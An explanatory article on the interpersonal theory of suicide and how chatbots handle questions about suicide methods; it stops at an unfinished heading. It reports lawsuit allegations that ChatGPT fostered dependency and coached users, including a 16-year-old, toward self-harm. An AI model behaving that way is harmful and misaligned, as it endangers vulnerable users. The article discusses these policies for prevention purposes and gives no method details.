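# Acquired capability for suicide and how chatbots should handle questions about methods

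## Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and the decision a chatbot policy must make

Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. In 2005, the American psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide to explain why. According to the theory, a wish to die leads to a serious attempt only in people who are also able to act on it. This ability, called acquired capability, comes from getting used to pain and losing some of the ordinary fear of death. The theory bears on a decision that chatbot makers now face. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, and some ask about methods, so a company has to decide in advance how its chatbot will respond.

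Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or find a local line elsewhere through the Find A Helpline directory.

### From suicidal thoughts to attempts

Clinicians use the term suicidal ideation for thinking about suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of killing oneself. It is far more common than suicidal behaviour. Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010), in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*, cite national estimates that 3.3% of Americans seriously consider suicide in a given year, 1.0% make a plan and 0.6% make an attempt. About 0.01% die by suicide. Fewer than one in five of the people who seriously consider suicide therefore attempt it within the year. Even if every death came from this group, more than 99% of them would not die by suicide that year.

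Newer counts follow much the same pattern. According to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* page, 14.3 million US adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. The country recorded 48,824 deaths by suicide that year, a rate of 14.4 per 100,000 people (about 0.014%) according to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026).

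*Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework* (Bayliss, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that worldwide there are an estimated 20 to 40 suicide attempts for every death, and one and a half to three further people with suicidal thoughts for every attempt. If each attempt stands for one person, 60% to 75% of people with suicidal thoughts make no attempt, compared with roughly 85% in the American figures for 2024. Both sets of figures support the claim that most people with suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide, but the exact share depends heavily on who does the counting and how they word the question.

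Older theories, such as the psychologist Edwin Shneidman's, held that people who attempt suicide differ from people who only think about it in how intensely they want to die. Joiner and his co-authors reject this. They argue that "people die by suicide because they can and because they want to", and that the desire and the ability have separate causes. In their account, the most dangerous desire arises when a person experiences both thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness and sees no prospect of either changing. Thwarted belongingness is the painful sense of having no close and caring ties, and perceived burdensomeness is the belief that others would be better off if one were gone. Acquired capability is a reduced fear of death and a raised tolerance of physical pain, gained through repeated painful or frightening experience. Only the small group of people with both the desire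 and the capability are likely to make a lethal attempt, or one they survive by chance.

Some of the evidence for separating desire from ability is independent of the rest of the theory. Depression greatly raises the risk of suicidal thoughts, but in the survey data that Van Orden and colleagues cite, it does not raise the risk of an attempt beyond what those thoughts account for. Disorders marked by agitation or poor impulse control do predict who moves from thoughts to a non-lethal attempt. Sex differences are also consistent with the distinction, since American women make about three times as many non-lethal attempts as men, while men die by suicide about four times as often. Thoughts and attempts have also followed different trends recently among adults. Suicide plans and attempts increased between 2021 and 2025, while serious thoughts of suicide showed no significant change. Among adolescents,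 all three fell. These findings come from a federal survey released in July by SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, and summarized in Becker's Behavioral Health's *US illicit drug use rose by 7.8 million people since 2021*.

None of this establishes that the missing factor is the one Joiner named. Agitation and poor impulse control differ from a reduced fear of death, and differences between men and women could reflect their knowledge of suicide methods and access to the means, which later theorists called practical capability. Bayliss and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of suicide capability and found too few on practical capability to support firm conclusions. This gap is awkward for chatbots because a system that explains a method directly adds to practical capability, whether or not it changes anyone's fear of death.

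### How many people raise suicide with a chatbot

The most widely used figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025, which estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A broader measure, which also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, came to 0.05% of messages. Journalists were still relying on these numbers in August 2026, when NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million weekly users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week.

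That total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It combines a share from one year with a user count from the next, and it covers a single company. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that a system able to catch most of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users express suicidal intent in a week, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other users. For every 100,000 users, it will flag 135 correctly and about 100 by mistake.

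The choice of definition changes the result even more than detection errors do. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations using two definitions. Only 0.21% were conversations in which an identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem, but 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. A figure for "suicidal conversations" means little unless the reader knows how broadly they were defined.

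*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50 in October 2025 and found that 35% used AI tools for mental health support at least once in a typical week. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for age, income, depressive symptoms and other characteristics. The sample came from a commercial panel, so the percentages do not describe the whole country, and the association cannot show whether suicidal people seek out chatbots or heavy use harms them. A weighted survey from June 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, so the chatbot's reply may be the only one some of them get.

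It is much less clear how many people would turn to a chatbot specifically about suicidal thoughts. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) described the rate as unknown when they began their 58-participant study, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*. None of these counts separates people who say they want to die from people who ask about methods.

### Three meanings of "discussing methods"

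A complaint that a chatbot "discussed suicide methods" with a user can describe three quite different things:

- Asking. The chatbot asks whether the user is thinking of suicide, has a plan, or has a method in mind.
- Talking about a method the user has named. The chatbot responds to what the user has already said and adds no fact about the method. It might ask whether the means are close at hand, or suggest that a friend take them away for now.
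- Supplying method information. The chatbot states facts that would make a method easier to choose, obtain or carry out.

Asking people directly about suicide is ordinary practice in suicide prevention. Courses such as Question, Persuade, Refer teach people with no clinical background to do it, and the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument, grades the answers from a passive wish to be dead up to active thoughts with a plan and some intent to act. A helper who does not ask cannot tell these levels apart. Chatbots already ask about safety often. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Each conversation opened with a disclosure of passive suicidal ideation, active ideation, or intent to act. The chatbot asked about the user's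 safety in 72.6% of first replies. That category covers more than questions about a plan or a method, so the share of replies that asked about either could be much lower.

The difficult distinction is between discussing a named method and supplying information about it. A chatbot can supply such information even when the user mentioned the method first. If a user asks whether a belief about a method is correct, either confirming or correcting it provides method information. So does stating a preference between two methods the user has listed, or helping with an obstacle the user has run into. In each case, the person learns or becomes more certain of something useful for an attempt. A chatbot can still talk about the method at some length without providing this information if it keeps to the person's situation, such as what has happened today, how near the means are, and who could come over.

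The three activities also raise different factual questions, so evidence about one does not carry over to the others. Asking and talking could do harm only psychologically, for instance if dwelling on a method made it less frightening. Supplying information could do harm more directly, because it adds to practical capability even if the person's fear doesn't change. Finding that asking about suicide is harmless therefore doesn't support answering questions about methods, and finding that published method details are dangerous is no reason to stop asking.

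### Refusal and safe completion

After a language model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further in how to respond to people, including how to refuse requests that the developer does not want it to fulfil. A refusal may be a one-sentence apology, or it may include an explanation and the number of a crisis line. A referral to a crisis line is little evidence of a chatbot's policy by itself, because chatbots gave one in all 2,550 conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, nearly always in the first reply, whatever else they went on to do.

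A safe completion is a response that leaves out the dangerous content but is otherwise as helpful as it can be. The term comes from OpenAI, where Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described a change in how the company trains its models. Under the older approach, training taught the model to sort requests: comply with the acceptable ones and refuse the rest. This works poorly when the user's purpose is unclear, as it often is. The newer approach judges the reply. During training, a grading system gives each reply a score for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two:

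*r* = *h* × *s*

Some made-up scores illustrate this. A full answer that breaks the safety rules has *s* = 0 and gets a reward of 0, however useful the user would have found it. A bare refusal with *s* = 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.2 gets 0.2. A reply that withholds the dangerous part and helps with everything else might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, and so get 0.7. Helpfulness here includes what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness, which is support for the user's underlying well-being and goals rather than for the literal request. When a user is suicidal, fulfilling the literal request can work against their well-being.

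Terminology varies across the field. Yuan and colleagues treat refusing with a reason and an alternative as a separate mode, for requests that a model cannot safely fulfil even in part. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering a model's replies while it runs, uses "constructive safe completions" for replies that refuse but also explain and offer something else. In a 2026 account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI includes both withholding details and redirecting the user toward safer alternatives among safe responses. In terms of the three meanings above, people use "refusing" both when a model declines to supply method information but keeps asking and talking, and when it declines the whole subject.

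Applying this research to suicide also requires care. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on about 9,000 prompts, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and they do not list suicide among the topics. Their central test for wrongdoing, whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", works well enough for questions about suicide methods. But they also say that when a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should disengage and politely refuse, even if the information requested is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it. This is sensible when the user plans to hurt other people, but a user who announces a plan to die has given the same signal of intent and is the person a chatbot has most reason to keep talking to.

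## How the theory says people become able to attempt suicide

Joiner argues that most suicidal people make no attempt because they, like almost everyone, are afraid of dying and of being hurt. Van Orden and colleagues, who set out the theory in most detail, think it would be very rare, and perhaps impossible, for anyone to be born with too little fear to prevent a suicide. They draw on the psychologists Öhman and Mineka, who argued that humans evolved to fear whatever threatened our ancestors' lives. A suicide attempt is such a threat, so the theory has to explain how some people overcome their fear of it.

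Two sets of older findings support this starting point. In a 1983 study by Linehan and others, people who had seriously considered suicide but never attempted it reported more fear of suicide than people who had attempted it. Laboratory studies led by Orbach found that people with recent suicidal behaviour tolerated more pain from electric shocks and heat than either psychiatric patients who were not suicidal or people who had come to an emergency department after an accident. The second comparison suggests that injury alone does not explain the difference. But the researchers took these measurements after the attempts, so the findings cannot show whether low fear and high pain tolerance made the attempts possible or resulted from them, both of which are part of the theory.

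### Habituation and opponent processes

Habituation is the weakening of a response, such as fear, when a person meets its cause again and again. To explain it, Van Orden and colleagues borrow a general theory of emotion from Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*. On this account, an event sets off a first feeling, *a*, which in turn sets off an opposite feeling, *b*. If *a* is fear, *b* is something like relief. What the person feels at any moment is the difference between them:

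net feeling = *a* − *b*

The opposing feeling, *b*, builds and fades slowly, so some of it remains after the event has ended and *a* has gone. With repetition, *b* starts sooner, grows stronger and lasts longer, while *a* stays roughly the same. Solomon and Corbit's example is parachuting. On a first jump people are often terrified, and after landing they look stunned for several minutes. Experienced jumpers are tense or even eager beforehand and exhilarated afterwards, sometimes for hours. Experiments on dogs showed a similar pattern in heart rate. During the first few electric shocks, it rose by as much as 150 beats a minute in some dogs, then dropped 20 to 30 beats below normal when the shock stopped. After several sessions it barely rose during the shocks, and the drop afterwards sometimes exceeded 50 beats.

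Some invented numbers show how fear can fall even though the first response never changes. Suppose that every parachute jump produces 10 units of fear, and that the opposing relief grows with practice:

| Jump | Fear (*a*) | Opposing relief (*b*) | Net fear during the jump | Relief just after landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5th | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10th | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

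Van Orden and colleagues apply this to self-harm, where the first responses are fear and pain and the opposing ones are emotional relief and reduced sensitivity to pain. Their one change is to let the first response weaken as well. If *a* had fallen to 7 by the tenth exposure in the example, the net figure would be −1, and the person would feel more relief than fear during the experience itself. When they wrote, there was evidence that mood can improve after self-harm without suicidal intent, but none on whether it improves during or after a suicide attempt.

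The change affects how long acquired capability should last. In Solomon and Corbit's theory, the opposing response weakens with disuse. If a parachutist stopped jumping for years, *b* might fall back to 2, and net fear would return to 8. If *a* had permanently dropped to 7, net fear would return only to 5. Van Orden and colleagues describe acquired capability as relatively stable, which fits their version better than the original. Under the original, capability should fade in people who have had no recent painful or frightening experience. *What is capability for suicide?*, by Gallyer, Hajcak and Joiner, reviews whether capability can change, among other questions. In *Fluidity in capability*, Bayliss (2023) measured it repeatedly over time.

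Opponent-process theory also limits what could count as practice. At first, only the original feeling can trigger the opposing response, so a parachutist must be frightened by a jump to feel exhilarated after it. A conversation that arouses no fear should therefore do little to build relief, although Solomon and Corbit allow that memories can come to trigger the opposing response through conditioning. Solomon's later restatement, *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), identifies the intensity, duration and spacing of exposures as crucial. The theory does not imply that every mention of suicide makes a person less afraid of it, and experiments would be needed to show whether a conversation can meet these conditions at all.

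### The four hypotheses

Van Orden and colleagues divide the path to a lethal attempt into four hypotheses:

1. **Passive thoughts.** Either complete thwarted belongingness or complete perceived burdensomeness is enough to make a person wish to be dead.
2. **Active desire.** A person who experiences both, and has no hope that either will change, wants to kill themselves.
3. **Intent.** Active desire turns into intent when the person has also lost some of their fear of death.
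4. **A lethal or near-lethal attempt.** This is most likely when a person with intent and reduced fear can also tolerate the pain involved.

Acquired capability has two parts: reduced fear, which lets a person form an intention to attempt suicide, and pain tolerance, which lets them carry it out. On this account, a chatbot user who is making plans has already lost some fear but may still be unable to tolerate the pain.

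The hypothesis about intent would be false if, among people with an active desire to die, those who feared suicide less were no more likely to intend it. The strictest prediction is that everyone with suicidal intent will show some fearlessness about suicide, so finding people with firm intent and undiminished fear would count against it. The proposed measure of fearlessness is a single question from the Beck Suicide Scale, a standard questionnaire, about whether the respondent has the courage or ability to die by suicide. Even an answer of "unsure" counts as reduced fear. But the question combines courage with ability, so someone with practical capability, meaning they have the means at home and know how to use them, might answer yes without any loss of fear.

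The theory is also unclear about which fear it means. Van Orden and colleagues refer sometimes to fear of death and sometimes to fear of suicide, but a person may be calm about being dead and still be terrified of attempting suicide. The developers of a newer questionnaire argue that fearlessness about suicide is the more relevant measure (their abstract appears in the Centre for Suicide Prevention's *Resource Tag* listing on acquired capability).

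The hypothesis about lethal attempts would be wrong if risk did not increase with the severity of the theory's factors, or if those factors occurred together more often in people who made non-lethal attempts than in people who died. It would also be wrong if people who called for help after starting an attempt had judged the pain more tolerable than people who survived only by chance. These predictions are hard to test well because researchers must rely on survivors' memories or, after a death, on what they can reconstruct about the person.

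It is also hard to say what would refute the theory as a whole. Van Orden and colleagues present its conditions as sufficient for serious suicidal behaviour but not necessary, which allows for other routes to suicide. Yet they also write that people must lose some of their fear in order to die by suicide. If that loss of fear is necessary, one clear case of someone who died by suicide without losing any fear would be a serious problem for the theory, but if the conditions are only sufficient, such a case would not count against it.

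### How people acquire the capability

The authors rank the sources of acquired capability only roughly. From strongest to weakest, they are:

- **Past suicide attempts**, which combine fear, pain and the act itself.
- **Near-attempts and practice.** This includes preparing for an attempt and stopping just short of it, and also imagining one's own suicide.
- **Combat and repeated self-injury**, which the authors call relatively direct routes.
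- **Other painful or frightening experiences**, such as childhood physical or sexual abuse, fights and contact sports.
- **Indirect exposure**, such as knowing someone who has attempted suicide or died by it.

The order of the last two is loose because the theory does not compare, for example, a history of fights with the loss of a friend to suicide. Without these weaker routes, the theory could not explain deaths on a first attempt, which make up as many as half of all suicides. But with them included, finding a painful or frightening experience in the history of a person who died by suicide is weak support for the theory, because nearly everyone has had one.

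Questionnaire results are consistent with the ranking. In the studies that Van Orden and colleagues describe, people with more past attempts reported more acquired capability, and those with several attempts reported the most. Van Orden and colleagues say it would have counted against the theory if people with past attempts had scored the same as everyone else. People with more painful and provocative experiences of other kinds also scored higher, even after adjustment for suicidal thoughts, depressive symptoms, age and gender. But people who were already fearless may be more likely to get into fights or take risks. Van Orden and colleagues accept that temperament and genes can make some people more likely to seek out such experiences, or to be changed by them. In *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, Klonsky and May (2015) cite later research by Joiner and others that found the capability to be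 largely genetic, which would mean that it is only partly acquired.

Joiner (2023), in the webinar slides *Empirical, Clinical, and Conceptual Evidence…*, describes a study that followed 239 women with anorexia for about 15 years, during which nine died by suicide. The researchers asked whether the women had died because starvation had left them physically frail or because living with it had accustomed them to pain. They concluded that all nine attempts would have killed healthy women too, which counts against frailty. This is indirect evidence for habituation, because nobody had measured whether the women's pain tolerance rose during the illness.

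Most of a user's acquired capability will have developed before they talk to a chatbot, and the chatbot cannot remove it. Van Orden and colleagues likewise note that therapists cannot change a patient's history, and they recommend directing treatment at thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness, which vary over time. For a chatbot, this suggests asking about past attempts to gauge risk and spending most of the conversation on why the person wants to die. The chatbot must also avoid adding to the person's capability, and three of the theory's claims concern how a conversation might do that.

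### Planning as mental practice

According to Van Orden and colleagues, a person who spends a long time planning an attempt is making practical arrangements and also getting used to the idea, which reduces their fear of it. The researchers call the second process mental practice and use it to explain why people who plan more tend to make more medically serious attempts. The practical arrangements could explain this just as well, because a careful planner may be better prepared but no less afraid.

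The claim that planning suicide reduces fear also fits awkwardly with the hypothesis about intent, which holds that people can imagine or plan suicide only after losing some of their fear. Both could be true if the process is gradual, so that a small loss of fear lets people imagine suicide and imagining it reduces their fear further. But a study that only found less fear among people with plans could not show which came first.

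If mental practice works as the theory proposes, a chatbot could do harm without giving any facts about a method. It might help a user go through a plan in sequence, write and rewrite a farewell letter, or play out the scene as fiction. A safeguard that checks replies only for dangerous facts would miss this. The features that Solomon identified make chatbots a particular concern, because habituation requires repeated, closely spaced exposure, and a user can return to the same scene every night for as long as they like.

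By the same reasoning, asking someone directly whether they have a plan is much less concerning, because the question is brief, calls for a short answer, and does not require them to picture the event in detail. Talking about what happened that day, or who could come over, would not amount to mental practice of suicide either. However, developers cannot use the theory to determine how long a discussion, or how vivid a description, would be enough to reduce fear.

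### Getting used to one method

Van Orden and colleagues also propose that habituation is largely specific to a method. A person who has come to tolerate the fear and pain of one method has not necessarily come to tolerate those of another. They use this to explain why people who cannot get access to their chosen method often do not switch to a different one. In one passage they write that such switching, known as method substitution, does not typically occur, and in another that it does not occur. The weaker claim is safer because their paper contains a counterexample to the stronger one.

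Proponents of the theory cite a study of US military personnel in which the method of suicide differed between branches, apparently in line with what members of each branch encountered in their work. They infer that people become used to what they are exposed to. But service members also know more about the equipment they work with and can reach it more easily, so the finding supports practical capability at least as well as habituation.

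The idea that habituation is highly specific also conflicts with the general routes described above, because it is hard to see how abuse or contact sports could then prepare someone for a suicide attempt that resembles neither. One solution is to treat the fear of death as common to all methods and pain tolerance as specific to each. Van Orden and colleagues come close to this by describing pain tolerance as method-specific, but they apply the idea to fear as well. The items in their questionnaire are about pain in general, such as whether the respondent can tolerate more pain than most people.

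If the capability for suicide is specific to a method, it would be more valuable for a chatbot to help a user put a named method out of reach. The protection could outlast the immediate crisis, because the person would have to overcome their fear again before using another method. Method specificity would also be a strong reason for the chatbot not to suggest or compare alternatives. A user who learned of another method might still be afraid of it, but the chatbot would have removed the practical obstacle and given them something new to rehearse. Because practice would build up around a single method, repeatedly returning to that method would be a worrying sign even in a user who never asked for new information about it.

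### Judging whether the pain is tolerable

In the theory, the last barrier to a lethal or near-lethal attempt is the person's judgement about pain. Van Orden and colleagues argue that the person must be completely convinced that the pain of the chosen method is tolerable. This judgement depends on how much pain they expect, how far their body has become used to pain, and how much they believe they can bear. Complete conviction is a very strict requirement, and Van Orden and colleagues offer no way to observe it at the time of an attempt. A survivor asked later may remember more or less certainty than they felt.

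Expected pain differs from the rest of acquired capability because it is a belief, which a single sentence can change, whereas habituation takes repeated experience. If a user asked a chatbot whether dying would hurt and it replied that a particular method was painless, the answer could immediately remove the final barrier to an attempt, even if the person's fear and pain tolerance had not otherwise changed.

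Saying that a method would hurt might strengthen the barrier to using that method, but it also points the user toward others, and after several such answers the user could compare methods by how painful they are. The theory also doesn't give good grounds for exaggerating the pain to frighten someone. Exaggeration would deter the user only from the method discussed, and a user who discovered it would have less reason to believe anything else the chatbot said.

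Someone who asks whether dying would hurt has probably not yet reached the complete conviction that the theory requires. A barrier may still be in place, which is a reason to keep the conversation going. The chatbot can decline to estimate the pain and ask what brought the question up, whether the person is thinking of acting now, and whether anyone is with them. The question may also come from grief for someone who has died or fear of a terminal illness, and asking is the simplest way to find out.

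### How later theories widened the idea of capability

The 2010 version of the theory does not treat knowledge of methods as a separate factor. Van Orden and colleagues mention the practical arrangements people make when planning suicide, and they suggest that restricting access to means may work partly by preventing people from acquiring capability. Later theorists kept Joiner's distinction between wanting to die and being able to act, but changed which factors they assigned to each. The two main successors are Klonsky and May's three-step theory and the model described most fully in O'Connor and Kirtley's *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour* (2018).

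| Theory | Source of suicidal thoughts | What makes an attempt more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal theory (2010) | Thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness | Reduced fear of death and raised pain tolerance |
| Three-step theory | Pain, usually psychological, together with hopelessness; thoughts become stronger when pain exceeds the person's connection to life | Dispositional, acquired and practical capability |
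| Integrated motivational-volitional model | Defeat or humiliation that leads to a sense of being trapped | Access to means, exposure to others' suicidal behaviour, reduced fear and raised pain tolerance, planning, impulsivity, mental imagery and past suicidal behaviour |

In the three-step theory, dispositional capability is what a person is largely born with, such as low sensitivity to pain. A severe fear of blood would reduce it. Acquired capability is Joiner's original idea, and practical capability is knowledge of a method and access to the means. Klonsky and May tested this three-part division in an online survey of 910 American adults, using a short questionnaire that scored each type separately. All three scores were higher in people who had attempted suicide than in people who had only thought about it, though the differences were small.

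The correlations between the scores suggest that practical capability is largely separate from acquired capability. Dispositional and acquired scores correlated at 0.58, but practical and acquired scores correlated at only 0.28. Squaring these figures shows that the first pair shares about 34% of its variation and the second about 8%. Someone can therefore know a lot about methods and still be very afraid, or have little fear and know almost nothing about methods. Practical scores were also more closely related to current suicidal thoughts (0.29) than acquired scores were (0.10). One plausible reason is that suicidal thoughts lead people to look up methods, which increases their practical capability. The survey cannot show whether this is the case because it took place at a single point in time.

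O'Connor and Kirtley use the term "volitional moderators" for the factors that turn suicidal thoughts into attempts. Among these, they list planning and mental imagery separately from reduced fear. They suggest that picturing one's own death rehearses the behaviour, and that people with detailed plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" are more likely to act. On this view, rehearsing suicide with a chatbot could be dangerous even if it caused no habituation and left the user just as afraid as before.

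Researchers also explain the effect of exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour in different ways. Joiner's theory holds that it reduces fear, while O'Connor and Kirtley propose that people may imitate what they have seen, or that suicide may come to mind more easily under stress. Bayliss and colleagues describe a review that classed such exposure as a practical contributor. These explanations can all be true, since a person who learns how a relative died may become less afraid of suicide and also learn about a method.

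Joiner has since moved in the same direction, and by 2023 he listed "pragmatics" beside fearlessness and pain tolerance as a component of capability. A 2017 review, *From ideation to action*, lists familiarity with suicide methods as one of the ways capability may operate, alongside fear of death and persistence through pain.

Most method information a chatbot could give would add only to practical capability. A reassuring answer about pain is an exception, because it would also weaken the fear of pain, a barrier that Joiner's theory treats as part of acquired capability.

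## Three policies for questions about suicide methods

Chatbot makers can choose among three broad policies for questions about suicide methods. Under the strictest, the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide and refers the user to a crisis line. A more moderate policy has it withhold method information but keep talking to the person. The most permissive lets it answer some questions about methods for some people, such as doctors and novelists. All three include crisis referrals, and none allows instructions for a user who says they want to die. They differ in what else the chatbot may do:

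| Policy | Ask whether the user has a plan | Talk about a method the user has named | Supply method information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the subject | No | No | No |
| Withhold method information | Yes | Yes, without adding facts | No |
| Answer some people | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, depending on who is asking and why |

A company can apply different policies to different users. In a September 2025 post about teenagers' safety, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a policy close to refusal for users under 18. For adults, ChatGPT would withhold suicide instructions by default but help with fiction that depicts a suicide.

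### Refusing the subject

The most detailed demands for refusal come from the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine ask a California court to make OpenAI automatically end conversations when "self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". They also want hard-coded refusals of questions about methods, age verification, parental controls, quarterly independent audits, and reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. The demand to end conversations was already in the family's original suit, which the Los Angeles Times (2025) covered in August 2025.

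The Raines argue that OpenAI once had a safer rule and gave it up. By their account, ChatGPT refused questions about self-harm outright when it launched in 2022. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told its models to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or quit the conversation. In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the models to take extra care in risky situations. *One pager on amended complaint*, a summary of the case, describes this as a move from "refuse" to "engage".

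According to the Raines, the new instructions contradicted each other because the model had to keep a conversation about self-harm going without encouraging self-harm. A model that stays in such a conversation for weeks has many more chances to get this wrong than one that ends it. The interpersonal theory offers another reason to end the conversation, which the Raines do not mention. Ending it would stop a chatbot from adding to a user's practical capability and cut short any mental practice.

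The strongest version of this policy also involves other people who can help the user. The Raines want OpenAI to escalate dangerous conversations as well as end them, and to tell the parents of a suicidal child. They object to a chatbot giving out a crisis line number and then continuing as before, because the number creates a false impression of safety. They also note that a psychotherapist in California needs a licence and must usually involve a parent when treating a child. A chatbot that keeps talking to a suicidal teenager does similar work without a licence or supervisor.

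The family also argues that OpenAI dropped refusals because they interrupted people's use of the product, and says that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a later private suit, likewise accuses OpenAI of designing GPT-4o to keep users talking and foster emotional dependency. If these claims are right, a company's own judgement that continued conversation is safe deserves extra scrutiny. The usage figures are weaker evidence, because a worsening crisis could have increased Adam's use whatever rules the model followed.

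OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI cites the number of referrals in its defense, but that number is also consistent with the Raines' claim that a referral does little good if the conversation then continues.

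The Raines are less clear about how much they want a chatbot to refuse. In one passage they ask the court to make OpenAI end conversations about methods, in another they refer to "self-harm content", and elsewhere they blame the company for abandoning a rule against discussing suicide at all. The narrowest rule would let a user talk about feeling hopeless until a method came up. But a chatbot following that rule could hardly ask whether the user has a plan, because an honest answer would end the conversation, and a user who learned this might stop answering honestly. The broadest rule avoids this problem by ending the conversation before the chatbot can ask.

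OpenAI has accepted part of this case for minors. In his September 2025 post, Altman wrote that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even in creative writing. If such a user had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. This policy is close to what the Raines want, but it depends on knowing who is under 18. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a change that month to its rules on how models should relate to teenagers.

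On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then coached people to harm themselves and others (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

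These suits put pressure on OpenAI but do not clearly favour refusal. The eight states are suing under consumer protection law, where much depends on whether a company told the truth about its product. A state could therefore win by proving that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, without the court having to decide whether a chatbot should discuss suicide. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) says the attorneys general are demanding strong safeguards. A chatbot that keeps talking but reliably withholds method information could also meet that demand.

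Legislators have asked for less than the Raines did. Under New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, a company must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and must refer that user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, a company that runs a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including crisis referrals. The company must also publish the details on its website, and people injured by a violation can sue.

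Neither law requires a chatbot to stop talking after making the referral, but California's wording could lead companies to design chatbots that do. If "content" about suicide means anything on the subject, it would include a chatbot asking whether the user is safe, but if it means content that encourages or assists suicide, a supportive conversation is lawful. From July 2027, companies must also report to the state on their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions, which suggests the broader meaning. A company unsure how a court would read the law may find it legally safer to refuse, whether or not that is safer for the user.

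### Withholding method information but continuing to talk

Supporters of continued conversation think that refusing to discuss suicide at all confuses saying you want to die, which usually expresses distress, with asking how to do it, which is a request for dangerous information. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot can refuse the request and still engage with the person. It cites suicide-prevention guidance that helpers should acknowledge distress, stay engaged and connect the person with support. A chatbot that only gives a crisis line number leaves out most of this and may not respond to what the person disclosed.

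OpenAI describes a similar policy for ChatGPT. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the chatbot refuses requests for harmful information, encourages people to contact someone they trust or a professional, and directs them to local crisis services. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took much the same position in a December 2025 post about users' well-being. It wants Claude to respond with care and compassion to people with suicidal thoughts, and to point them towards helplines, professionals, or friends and family.

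In both descriptions, the conversation is a way to reach other people. NPR also interviewed Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University. She said that AI tools do not connect people at risk to the right kind of help, and that someone who intends to die needs a person trained to assess suicide risk. Her criticism applies to any chatbot that recommends a crisis line without finding out whether the user called. It also gives a chatbot a specific reason to continue the conversation, which is to ask whether the user called and, if not, what stopped them.

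#### How developers train a model to withhold part of an answer

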